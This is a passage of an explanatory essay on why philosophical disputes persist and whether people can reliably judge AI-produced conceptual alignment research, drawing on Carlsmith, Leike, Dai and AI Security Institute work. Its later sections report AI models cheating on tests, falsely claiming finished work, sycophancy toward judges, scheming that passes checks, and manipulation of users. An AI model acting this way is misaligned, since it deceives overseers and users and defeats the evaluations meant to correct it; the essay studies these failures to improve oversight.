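In the second row, Ann's odds are still sixteen times Ben's, as they were at the start. Their original disagreement remains, but the evidence has made it too small to matter for most purposes. In the last row, Ben thinks each observation is three times as likely if the claim is false, and the same five observations leave him and Ann almost completely opposed.

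Two reasonable people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts following an election in which two parties each have two candidates. Both experts learn who won the primaries. One thought the first party's winner was the weakest of the four candidates, so he lowers that party's chance of winning the election from 42% to 33%. The other thought she was the strongest, so he raises it from 58% to 67%. Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence drives two people apart in this way exactly when the more doubtful person thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is false, and the more confident person thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is true.

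In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when two people can expect shared evidence to bring their opinions together. Suppose they follow Bayes' rule and see the same endless stream of evidence, which would eventually settle every question they have opinions about. If the first person gives zero probability to everything the second rules out, the first is certain that their opinions will become arbitrarily close. If they rule out exactly the same things, both are certain of this, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains.

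Parmigiani (2012) sums this up in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* as agreement among all rational and "not too opinionated" people who have enough common data. This summary makes the conditions sound easier to meet than they are. Nielsen and Stewart point out that rationality doesn't require two people to rule out the same things, and that the theorem concerns what each person expects, and those expectations could be wrong. They show that under a weaker condition, people can be sure only that they will either agree or polarise in the long run.

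The condition that the evidence would settle the question is also hard to meet. For example, more observations of the usual kind can't settle the disagreement between supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation and of many worlds, because both expect the same results.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people can fail to agree even when the evidence looks decisive. In its model, two people watch the same endless series of signals to learn which of two states the world is in, but they are slightly unsure how often each signal occurs in each state. However small this uncertainty is, it can take a form that leaves each person almost certain that she will learn the truth and that the other will end up with a clearly different belief. In an example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook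 that covers this result, the two end up with different beliefs whatever signals they see.

Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of such uncertainty. A department chair tells a university president that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers there would impress the president more than three, but two thousand would make her doubt the chair's claim. People who started with different guesses about the journal could therefore draw different conclusions from the same list of papers.

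The result holds if people give enough weight to extreme possibilities, but not if they treat these as vanishingly rare. Even when it holds, the two people may have nearly the same beliefs for a long time before they drift apart. They also continue to agree about which signals to expect. Similarly, two philosophers could agree on exactly how many people will object to pushing someone in front of a trolley and still disagree about whether pushing is wrong.

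Philosophers are far more than slightly unsure how to read such evidence. Smith notes that they seriously disagree about whether intuitions count as evidence at all. They also don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the theorems show that even perfect reasoning wouldn't guarantee agreement.

### Chalmers's explanations

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers first points to how easily philosophers can reject a premise. Scientists and mathematicians can start from observations or axioms that hardly anyone in their field would deny, and still reach surprising conclusions. Philosophers' arguments for positive answers to big questions nearly always need some premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much else. The opponent usually keeps her old view in a more careful form.

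Most of the cases fit this. An atheist can answer a valid argument for God by rejecting one of its premises, and American geologists could explain the shared fossils by sunken strips of land. After 1966, supporters of fixed continents had no plausible explanation left for the magnetic stripes. But the abc dispute shows that shared premises aren't enough, because Mochizuki and his critics accept the same axioms and rules of inference and still disagree about his proof.

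Chalmers thinks the freedom to reject premises itself needs explaining, and he considers seven deeper causes. One is that philosophical questions are too far from any data. He doubts this is enough, since scientists also study the distant past and the very small. Continental drift supports his doubt, because that dispute closed even though nobody could watch Pangaea break up.

Distance from data explains more if it means that the rival views predict the same observations. Vine, Matthews and Morley found an observation that could show whether continents move, and Bell found one that could rule out Einstein's view. The Copenhagen and many-worlds interpretations still lack such a test, although physicists have some of the best data in science. The dispute over extinction risk partly fits too, because the two camps made much the same predictions for the next few years.

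Another possible cause of lasting disagreement is that some questions have no right answer. Chalmers has some sympathy for this view of ethics and of parts of ontology, the study of what exists. The reversal of moral opinion about same-sex relations does little to test it, because opinion could change like that whether or not there are moral facts. But lasting disagreement is poor evidence that a question has no right answer, because informed people are also far apart on questions that certainly have one, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Mochizuki's earlier results.

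Some disputes may also stay open because people use words differently. Chalmers thinks that debates about free will are partly verbal, though a real dispute often remains once the words are clear. Many of the disagreements in the ratings of philosophical critiques came from different readings of the text and shrank after discussion, which supports this view. But verbal confusion probably doesn't explain much of the dispute about extinction, because the study that brought the two camps together found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as a cause.

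Careers and loyalties influence what philosophers believe, but Chalmers observes that they influence scientists too. American geologists who had published more were more hostile to continental drift, yet geologists accepted it once the measurements came in. Social pressure can delay agreement, but it explains a lasting difference between fields only if something about philosophical questions makes that pressure harder to overcome.

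Chalmers's last two explanations concern the limits of human minds. Perhaps some flaw in our psychology keeps us from seeing philosophical truths, or perhaps we didn't evolve to be good at philosophy because it gave our ancestors no advantage. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen suspect that we aren't clever enough. Van Inwagen argues from our poor record that we aren't far above the level philosophy requires. Being only just at that level would be a coincidence, he says, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem to be only just clever enough for a great deal of science and mathematics, so the coincidence isn't so unlikely.

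The abc dispute shows human limits most clearly, because few people can follow Mochizuki's 600 pages. But limited ability can't fully explain the other disputes, because the same people succeed at some questions and not others. Physicists, for example, agree about their measurements but not about what quantum mechanics means.

Chalmers thinks a full explanation of why philosophical disputes stay open would have to say both what is special about philosophical questions and why human minds or institutions are bad at answering them. He thinks each of his explanations may be partly right but that nobody has a full one. The cases suggest that philosophical questions are special because people can't carry out any observation or calculation that rival camps would interpret in the same way. Chalmers could fairly object that this only restates the problem, because it doesn't explain why philosophical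 questions lack such checks.

### Questions that left philosophy

Philosophers' most popular explanation is a selection effect, which Chalmers calls disciplinary speciation. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy. When people find a reliable way to answer some philosophical questions, the study of those questions becomes a new field and people stop calling them philosophical. The questions left in philosophy will look intractable even if philosophers have been quite successful.

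The PhilPapers Surveys mostly covered live disputes, so they can understate how many of philosophy's questions have been settled. Suppose philosophers once had 100 open questions, and their successors learned how to settle 40 of them, all of which now belong to other departments. A survey of philosophers that covered only the other 60 would find disagreement on every one and suggest that philosophy had settled nothing, when 40% of the original questions had been settled.

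Chalmers avoids much of this problem by asking what became of philosophy's big questions from 1809 or 1909, after physics had split off. Several fields left philosophy later, but he thinks the questions they resolved were a small fraction of its big questions at the time. That is plausible, but he hasn't counted the questions.

A new field can also leave the original question unanswered. Psychologists have not settled how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. Chalmers thinks logic and physics have come closer to answering the big questions they inherited.

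*What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?* describes an example from neuroscience. Some researchers think that visual consciousness requires activity in networks linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. Others think that activity in the visual areas at the back is enough. Scientists now study the question in laboratories and agree on the data, but they still have a philosophical dispute about how to interpret them. This is partly because they disagree about whether a person must be able to report an experience for it to be conscious.

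Selection also can't explain why some questions stayed in philosophy and others left. If a teacher removes every solved puzzle from a box, that explains why the box contains only unsolved ones, but not why they went unsolved. The difference could be pure luck, but Chalmers finds it implausible that all the questions were equally easy to settle.

The dispute over quantum mechanics makes luck an even less likely explanation. Physicists tested local realism and largely settled that part of the dispute, while the part without a test stayed open, even though both parts always belonged to physics. Disputes in any field seem to close because people find a way to check the answers.

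Selection therefore accounts for much of the difference between philosophy and science today, but for less of the difference in what became of their old questions. Even Frances, who defends philosophical progress, concedes that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the questions of 1915. Selection also offers little reassurance to someone judging a philosophical argument now, because it implies that the argument concerns a question whose answers nobody has learned to check. But like Bell's result, it is a good reason not to call any such question permanently insoluble.

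### Whether agreement in philosophy is evidence

Agreement among philosophers would be useful to other people only if it were a sign of truth. Smith doubts that it would be, because of myside bias.

Suppose that 70% of the people who enter a field already accept some view, and that everyone has a 90% chance of keeping their initial opinion, whether or not it is true. Then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, will end up accepting the view. The majority would be just as large if the view were false, so we can learn from its size who entered the field, but not whether the view is true.

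Smith expects this bias to be strongest on questions that people care about before they study philosophy, such as whether God exists or what governments should do. Few people start out with strong feelings about the rules of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. But students can become attached to abstract views early in their training. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that most of his Oxford peers accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most people of his generation who studied at Harvard rejected it. Better arguments at one university probably don't explain the difference.

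Some philosophers abandon views they were known for. Frank Jackson, for example, came to reject his own famous argument against physicalism. Smith replies that the bias is only a tendency, and that it helps explain why such conversions are rare. But conversions may be better evidence than the size of the majority. If people usually keep the views they started with, it means more when many of them change their minds in the same direction. De Cruz's volunteers from the philosophy of religion may be an example, since more of them had moved away from theism than toward it.

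Scientists have the same bias, but Smith argues that their agreement still has value because they mostly agree about what counts as evidence and can usually collect more of it. The history of continental drift supports her argument, because agreement among American geologists was also poor evidence until they had data that could show they were wrong.

By the same reasoning, agreement between philosophers should count for more on some questions than on others. If people who wanted an argument to succeed admit that it contains a mistake, myside bias can't easily explain their verdict. Smith allows that such exceptions may exist but thinks they are very hard to identify. Philosophical agreement is therefore weak evidence in general, though it isn't always worthless.

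### When a lasting dispute is worthwhile

Philosophers who never agree may still achieve something by arguing. *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?* first sets out the case against such disputes. A dispute can't reveal who is right if both sides are right, either because they mean different things by their words or because the truth depends on each side's standards. Nor can it if neither side is right, or if one side is right but can't convince the other with reasons. If none of these conditions held, able people who share their evidence should settle the matter in a reasonable time. When they don't, the best explanation seems to be that the dispute is pointless.

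This is a better argument than predicting that an old question will never be answered. Mathematicians took centuries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but until then they knew they didn't have a proof, whereas people in a lasting dispute each think they already have the answer.

The paper replies that some disputes are really about the best way to understand a concept, and that people can settle these and learn something. Its main example is a long controversy in mathematics over functions, which led to a theoretical breakthrough. This example refutes the claim that every lasting dispute is pointless. It is less encouraging for philosophy, because mathematicians can test a new definition by what it helps them prove, and philosophers rarely have such a good test.

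Smith thinks philosophy is valuable even without agreement on the answers. People who want to protect democracy, for example, have to know what they are protecting and what could justify it, and philosophers can clarify both without agreeing on a final theory. This is a fair defence of philosophy, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know which theory is true.

The sociologist Kieran Healy, in *Conversational Disciplines*, argues that fields can function despite lasting disagreement about big questions if their members broadly agree on how to evaluate contributions. Without such agreement, they may have no real discussion. He also thinks debates probably end more often because people exhaust the topic, grow bored or retire than because they find a good answer. So the end of a dispute is weak evidence that anyone has solved it, unless we can identify what changed people's minds.

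## Whether human judgement can be relied on for AI-produced conceptual work

Many AI safety researchers want AI systems to do a growing share of their work, because human researchers are few and slow. Much of this work consists of experiments on AI models, which people can check in the usual ways. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries more about the part that people can judge only by thinking and arguing. ("Alignment" means getting AI systems to act as people intend.) His argument has three premises.

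1. Getting good work from an AI depends on being able to tell good work from bad.
2. Some of the work that AI safety needs, such as overall strategies and threat models (accounts of how an AI could cause a disaster), is conceptual in this sense.
3. People judge conceptual work poorly, as the long disagreements in philosophy, politics and futurism show.

If all three are true, it is risky to rely on human judgement to get such work from AI. Carlsmith doesn't think the project is hopeless, and he already finds AI models better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates.

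### How evaluation fails

An AI may play to the judge's biases, which researchers call sycophancy. Deep Research may have done this when it came to agree with Quiggin about the ravens. An AI may also cheat the evaluation directly, for example by bypassing the tests meant to show whether its program works. The other failure that Carlsmith names is cluelessness, when the judge can't tell what to think of the work. This is probably the least dangerous of these failures, because a judge who knows she can't assess the work can withhold her approval.

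AI models already cheat often on hard tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. The developers could count these cases because they knew that no honest solution existed, but nobody has comparable knowledge when judging a strategy for the next ten years.

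### Whether good work is easier to recognise than to produce

Developers can train an AI directly on judges' verdicts. Even if they don't, they improve it by trying changes and looking at the results. Both methods depend on someone being able to tell whether the results are good. This is the argument for the first premise.

Judges don't have to be able to do the work themselves. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can choose a phone they could never build. He grants that there are exceptions.

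Arithmetic shows most clearly that an answer can be easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right, whoever suggested it. Sports and phones can be checked too, since a match has a score and a customer soon finds out whether she likes her phone. We can therefore learn little from these examples about work that has no such check.

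Leike has said he is less confident about philosophy. In a discussion with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, under one of Leike's posts, he said that philosophy is often much harder to evaluate than technical work, and he wasn't sure that evaluating it is always easier than producing it. He found it easier to imagine an AI writing a charismatic, persuasive manifesto that was very hard to refute than doing the same with false claims about mathematics or data. But he doubted that people have to solve many new philosophical problems to prevent the worst outcomes, and he thought the question of which beings matter morally could wait.

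Dai asked Leike how likely it was that training AI to do philosophy would work, that it would clearly fail, or that it would seem to work while persuasive but wrong arguments fooled everyone. Dai worried about people being fooled, but he also worried about a clear failure, because people might discover it only once AI had matched them at everything except philosophy. He also thought moral questions couldn't wait, since AIs or their supporters would soon argue for AI rights and somebody would have to respond to those arguments.

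The two men largely agreed that philosophy is hard to evaluate, but disagreed about how much depends on it. The experiments on persuasion make Dai's fear of being fooled more credible, since participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

There is also reason to doubt the first premise. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution never selected people for being right about Newcomb's problem. It produced general intelligence, which people then used for philosophy. AI might become good at philosophy in the same way, without anyone grading its philosophy. The blogger gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

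An AI might produce good philosophy without anyone evaluating its work, but people would have to evaluate the work before they had good reason to trust it or could sensibly act on it.

### How much of the work is conceptual

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as top human alignment researchers without major advances that only argument can assess. He expects that getting from there to safe superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will require more such advances. Even the first step involves some conceptual work, because someone has to judge whether many separate results add up to a good case that the AI is safe.

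That judgement is easy to get wrong even if every result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

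Now suppose that all ten papers share an assumption about how AI models work, and that there is a 10% chance it is false. If it is false, a scheming AI would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The overall chance of scheming is then about 9%, roughly ninety times as high as before. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared assumption, so an eleventh paper that also relied on it would hardly reduce that risk.

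Some conceptual claims become testable later. Debate between AIs was mostly a theoretical proposal in 2018, and researchers have since tested it with human judges. This helps the field, but a company that has to decide this month whether to release an AI can't wait for the test. Carlsmith counts work as conceptual only if no test is available when people need to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity took a great deal of conceptual thinking, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics.

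Readers of Carlsmith's essay disputed this way of dividing research, arguing that ordinary science is full of conceptual work. One had found two estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. The reader suspected that the shorter one measured how fast the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers, so catching such an error requires someone to notice that the researchers aren't measuring what they think they are.

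Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can check it, not by the thinking it takes, and that another experiment could probably test the reader's explanation. The reader's better objection was that people can usually check an omission that an AI points out in a paper, but can't check its claim that the paper overlooks nothing. Carlsmith answered that developers face the same problem when they use AI for other research, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve it. That may be true, but it doesn't make the problem smaller. The second premise probably covers more research than he intended, including parts of experiments that look easy to check.

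Another reader thought Carlsmith should have dropped his categories and just asked how easy a piece of work is to verify. This reader argued that scientists with good judgement often see the answer early and then collect evidence until the others have to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't do this, in the reader's view, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them may rise in the field and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he still wanted to explain what makes some work easier to verify. He considered experiments and formal methods among the most important factors.

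### Matching the best experts

The third premise matters less if the goal is modest. Carlsmith wants AI to do research as well as top human experts, and then to do enough of it to eventually find the truth. Judges would then only need to recognise expert-level work, without knowing which experts are right. He says analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which arguments are new and which objections are forceful, even if they disagree about the big questions.

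There is little evidence that people can reliably judge AI-produced conceptual work. A small group that rated objections agreed fairly well with each other, but scientific referees agree much less, and there are no good figures for philosophy journals. Alignment experts also disagree about which research in their field is good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, described such a dispute in an interview that Carlsmith quotes. He said effective altruists had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher. Both men were honest, he said, and "people can't figure out who's right". He expected AIs' claims to be even harder to check, because AIs are far more alien and may be lying.

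This is a good argument against relying on people to settle the largest questions about alignment. It is weaker evidence about smaller tasks, since someone who can't tell whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right may still spot a mistake in an essay by either. But it also makes "expert-level" ambiguous, because admirers of one might train an AI on examples that admirers of the other would reject.

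People who can evaluate their colleagues' research may not be able to evaluate equally good research from an AI, because they rarely judge colleagues by the work alone. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which relies on what the judge knows about where the work came from. For example, a detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one that good. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect could easily have invented it.

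Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to be right, but they can't assume this about an AI trained to win human approval. Bowkis and colleagues expect such training to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose a human author makes ten errors and a reviewer catches nine. An AI trained on that reviewer's approval makes only three errors, all of a kind she misses. After review, the AI's paper has three errors left and the human's has one.

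The numbers are invented, but Wen and colleagues found a similar effect. After they trained models on human feedback, evaluators accepted more of the models' wrong answers. AI errors may also be unlike those reviewers are used to. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

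### Planted errors and withheld answers

Researchers can test judges on work with known faults. Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who can't see what is wrong with them, and checking whether those people can find the mistakes with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

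Such tests can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, along with 40 real ones. If they are as likely to notice a real error as a planted one, there were 50 real errors and they missed 10. If they are only half as likely, there were 100 and they missed 60. So planted errors are most useful if they resemble the errors AI makes, which may be hard to arrange if reviewers don't notice the AI's errors. People also have to agree that a planted error is an error, which in philosophy limits the test to fairly clear mistakes.

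Developers can check an AI's forecasts against events it hasn't seen. They can ask it about things that happened after its training data ended, or train a separate model only on older data, which costs far more. The same method works for research. Physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce a new result in that field with the help of an AI that hasn't seen it.

Forecasts can be scored against what actually happens. But forecasting tests mostly cover short periods, and in the tournament on extinction risk, people's accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relationship with their long-range views. Testing a model now on thirty-year forecasts would require training it only on text at least thirty years old, and there is much less of that. Carlsmith also suggests having AIs forecast the future of a simulated civilisation, which researchers can run forward as far as they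 like. This would produce plenty of outcomes to score forecasts against, but it isn't clear how much skill at predicting a simple simulated world carries over to the real one.

### Debate and formal proof

AI can also help people judge work directly, by debating its merits or by dividing it into smaller questions. Debate experiments have had mixed results, and most used questions with known answers. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they listened to AI debates and each checked only a small part.

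Bowkis and colleagues have two further doubts about dividing the work. First, some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one AI is to the safety of another, and dividing the work helps only if people can answer those questions better than the original one. Second, someone has to combine the answers, and no existing method does this well if the answers share assumptions, as in the example of the ten papers.

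Judges might also do better if they could see the choices behind an AI's answer. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that presents an answer as the result of a series of decisions. If a user asks whether we should fear death, it may first ask whether she thinks death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. She can then change her choice and see how the answer changes.

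The 15 participants, who used the system for philosophy, poetry or writing rules for AI behaviour, said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer. Their reports don't show that they judged answers more accurately. The system could still make some sycophancy easier to notice, because a reader can see where the AI chose an assumption that suits her.

Formal proof is the most reliable check where people can use it. Carlsmith thinks the clearest progress in philosophy has come from formal work such as impossibility results, which prove that no theory can have a certain set of features. Alignment researchers have also tried to define concepts such as agency mathematically.

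But people still have to judge a formal proof's definitions and premises, which are often what they were arguing about in the first place.

### Trusting the process

When people can't judge a piece of work, they may still be able to judge the AI that produced it. Carlsmith suggests studying how AIs perform as tasks get harder to check. Suppose people can evaluate physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems of difficulty 3. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception.

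Bentham's Bulldog describes a bolder version, which Carl Shulman devised. Developers would train many highly capable AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more weight to intuitions or by preferring simpler theories. They would then find out which ways of reasoning do best at mathematics, science and forecasting, and trust the AIs that use them on questions that nobody can check.

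Choosing an AI by how well it answers checkable questions is much better than choosing the one whose philosophy people like most. Its weakness is that several AIs might do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about ethics. Their results would then give no basis for choosing between them, just as experiments give no basis for choosing between the main interpretations of quantum mechanics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to start with, and success in physics might not select for those.

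Bowkis and colleagues have the same worry about extrapolation in general. Developers could train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI's skill at predicting their results won't measure it well either. Nobody can directly measure how well an ability carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. A scheming AI could also behave well on the tasks people check and badly on the rest.

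The blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes another plan, in which philosophers grade AIs, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on each generation being able to recognise philosophy that is slightly better than its own. If each round has a 95% chance of picking better philosophers, and the rounds are independent, the chance that all ten of ten rounds go right is only about 60%. Bentham's Bulldog would look for agreement between different AIs as a sign of truth, but AIs trained on much the same data may agree because they share the same mistakes.

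People can also write down how experts reason and have an AI apply that reasoning. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They interviewed experts about particular AI answers, turned their reasoning into written standards and had other experts label examples. They then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels. When two experts rated the neutrality of AI news reporting, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

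These are good results, though they come from a company that builds such judges, and only from news reporting. The method also copies the experts' mistakes. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that expert intuition is reliable only when a field is regular enough to learn and the experts have had long practice with feedback. By this standard, philosophers' intuitions are poor ones to copy.

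### Why philosophy may be the hardest case

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a later essay Carlsmith wrote while working at Anthropic, suggests that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than forecasts or safety arguments. People can practise on forecasts whose outcomes are already known, but ethics has nothing similar. There may also be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept to new cases, in which case developers would have to teach AI to extend it the way people would if they thought carefully.

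He expects very capable AIs to know how people would do this, so the main challenge is getting the AIs to do it. He recommends training them on good examples of people applying a principle to an unfamiliar case, because most academic papers argue about theories instead. Most of his other suggestions are the same as for conceptual work in general.

In a comment on the essay, Dai argued that this underestimates the difficulty. He didn't think human judgements seemed safe if a far more capable AI was optimising for them. He also argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. In his view, developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone, have AI reproduce every tradition, or find some compromise, and he found none of these attractive.

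Carlsmith partly anticipates this objection by limiting what AI philosophy has to achieve. He argues that people make philosophical mistakes all the time and usually survive them, and that an AI doesn't need a subtle theory of ethics to know that it shouldn't kill everyone. Many hard questions, in his view, can wait until safer AIs can help with them.

He makes an exception for manipulation. Advanced AIs will be able to predict how people respond to what they say, and nobody has a good account of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Even an AI built to behave well can't always settle the matter by asking people, because it may be able to predict that they will give one answer if it describes the situation one way and the opposite answer if it describes it another way. Philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases changed with the order in which they read the cases, so consulting experts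 wouldn't remove the problem. This question also can't wait for better AI philosophers, because the AIs used to develop those philosophers could already be manipulating the people using them.
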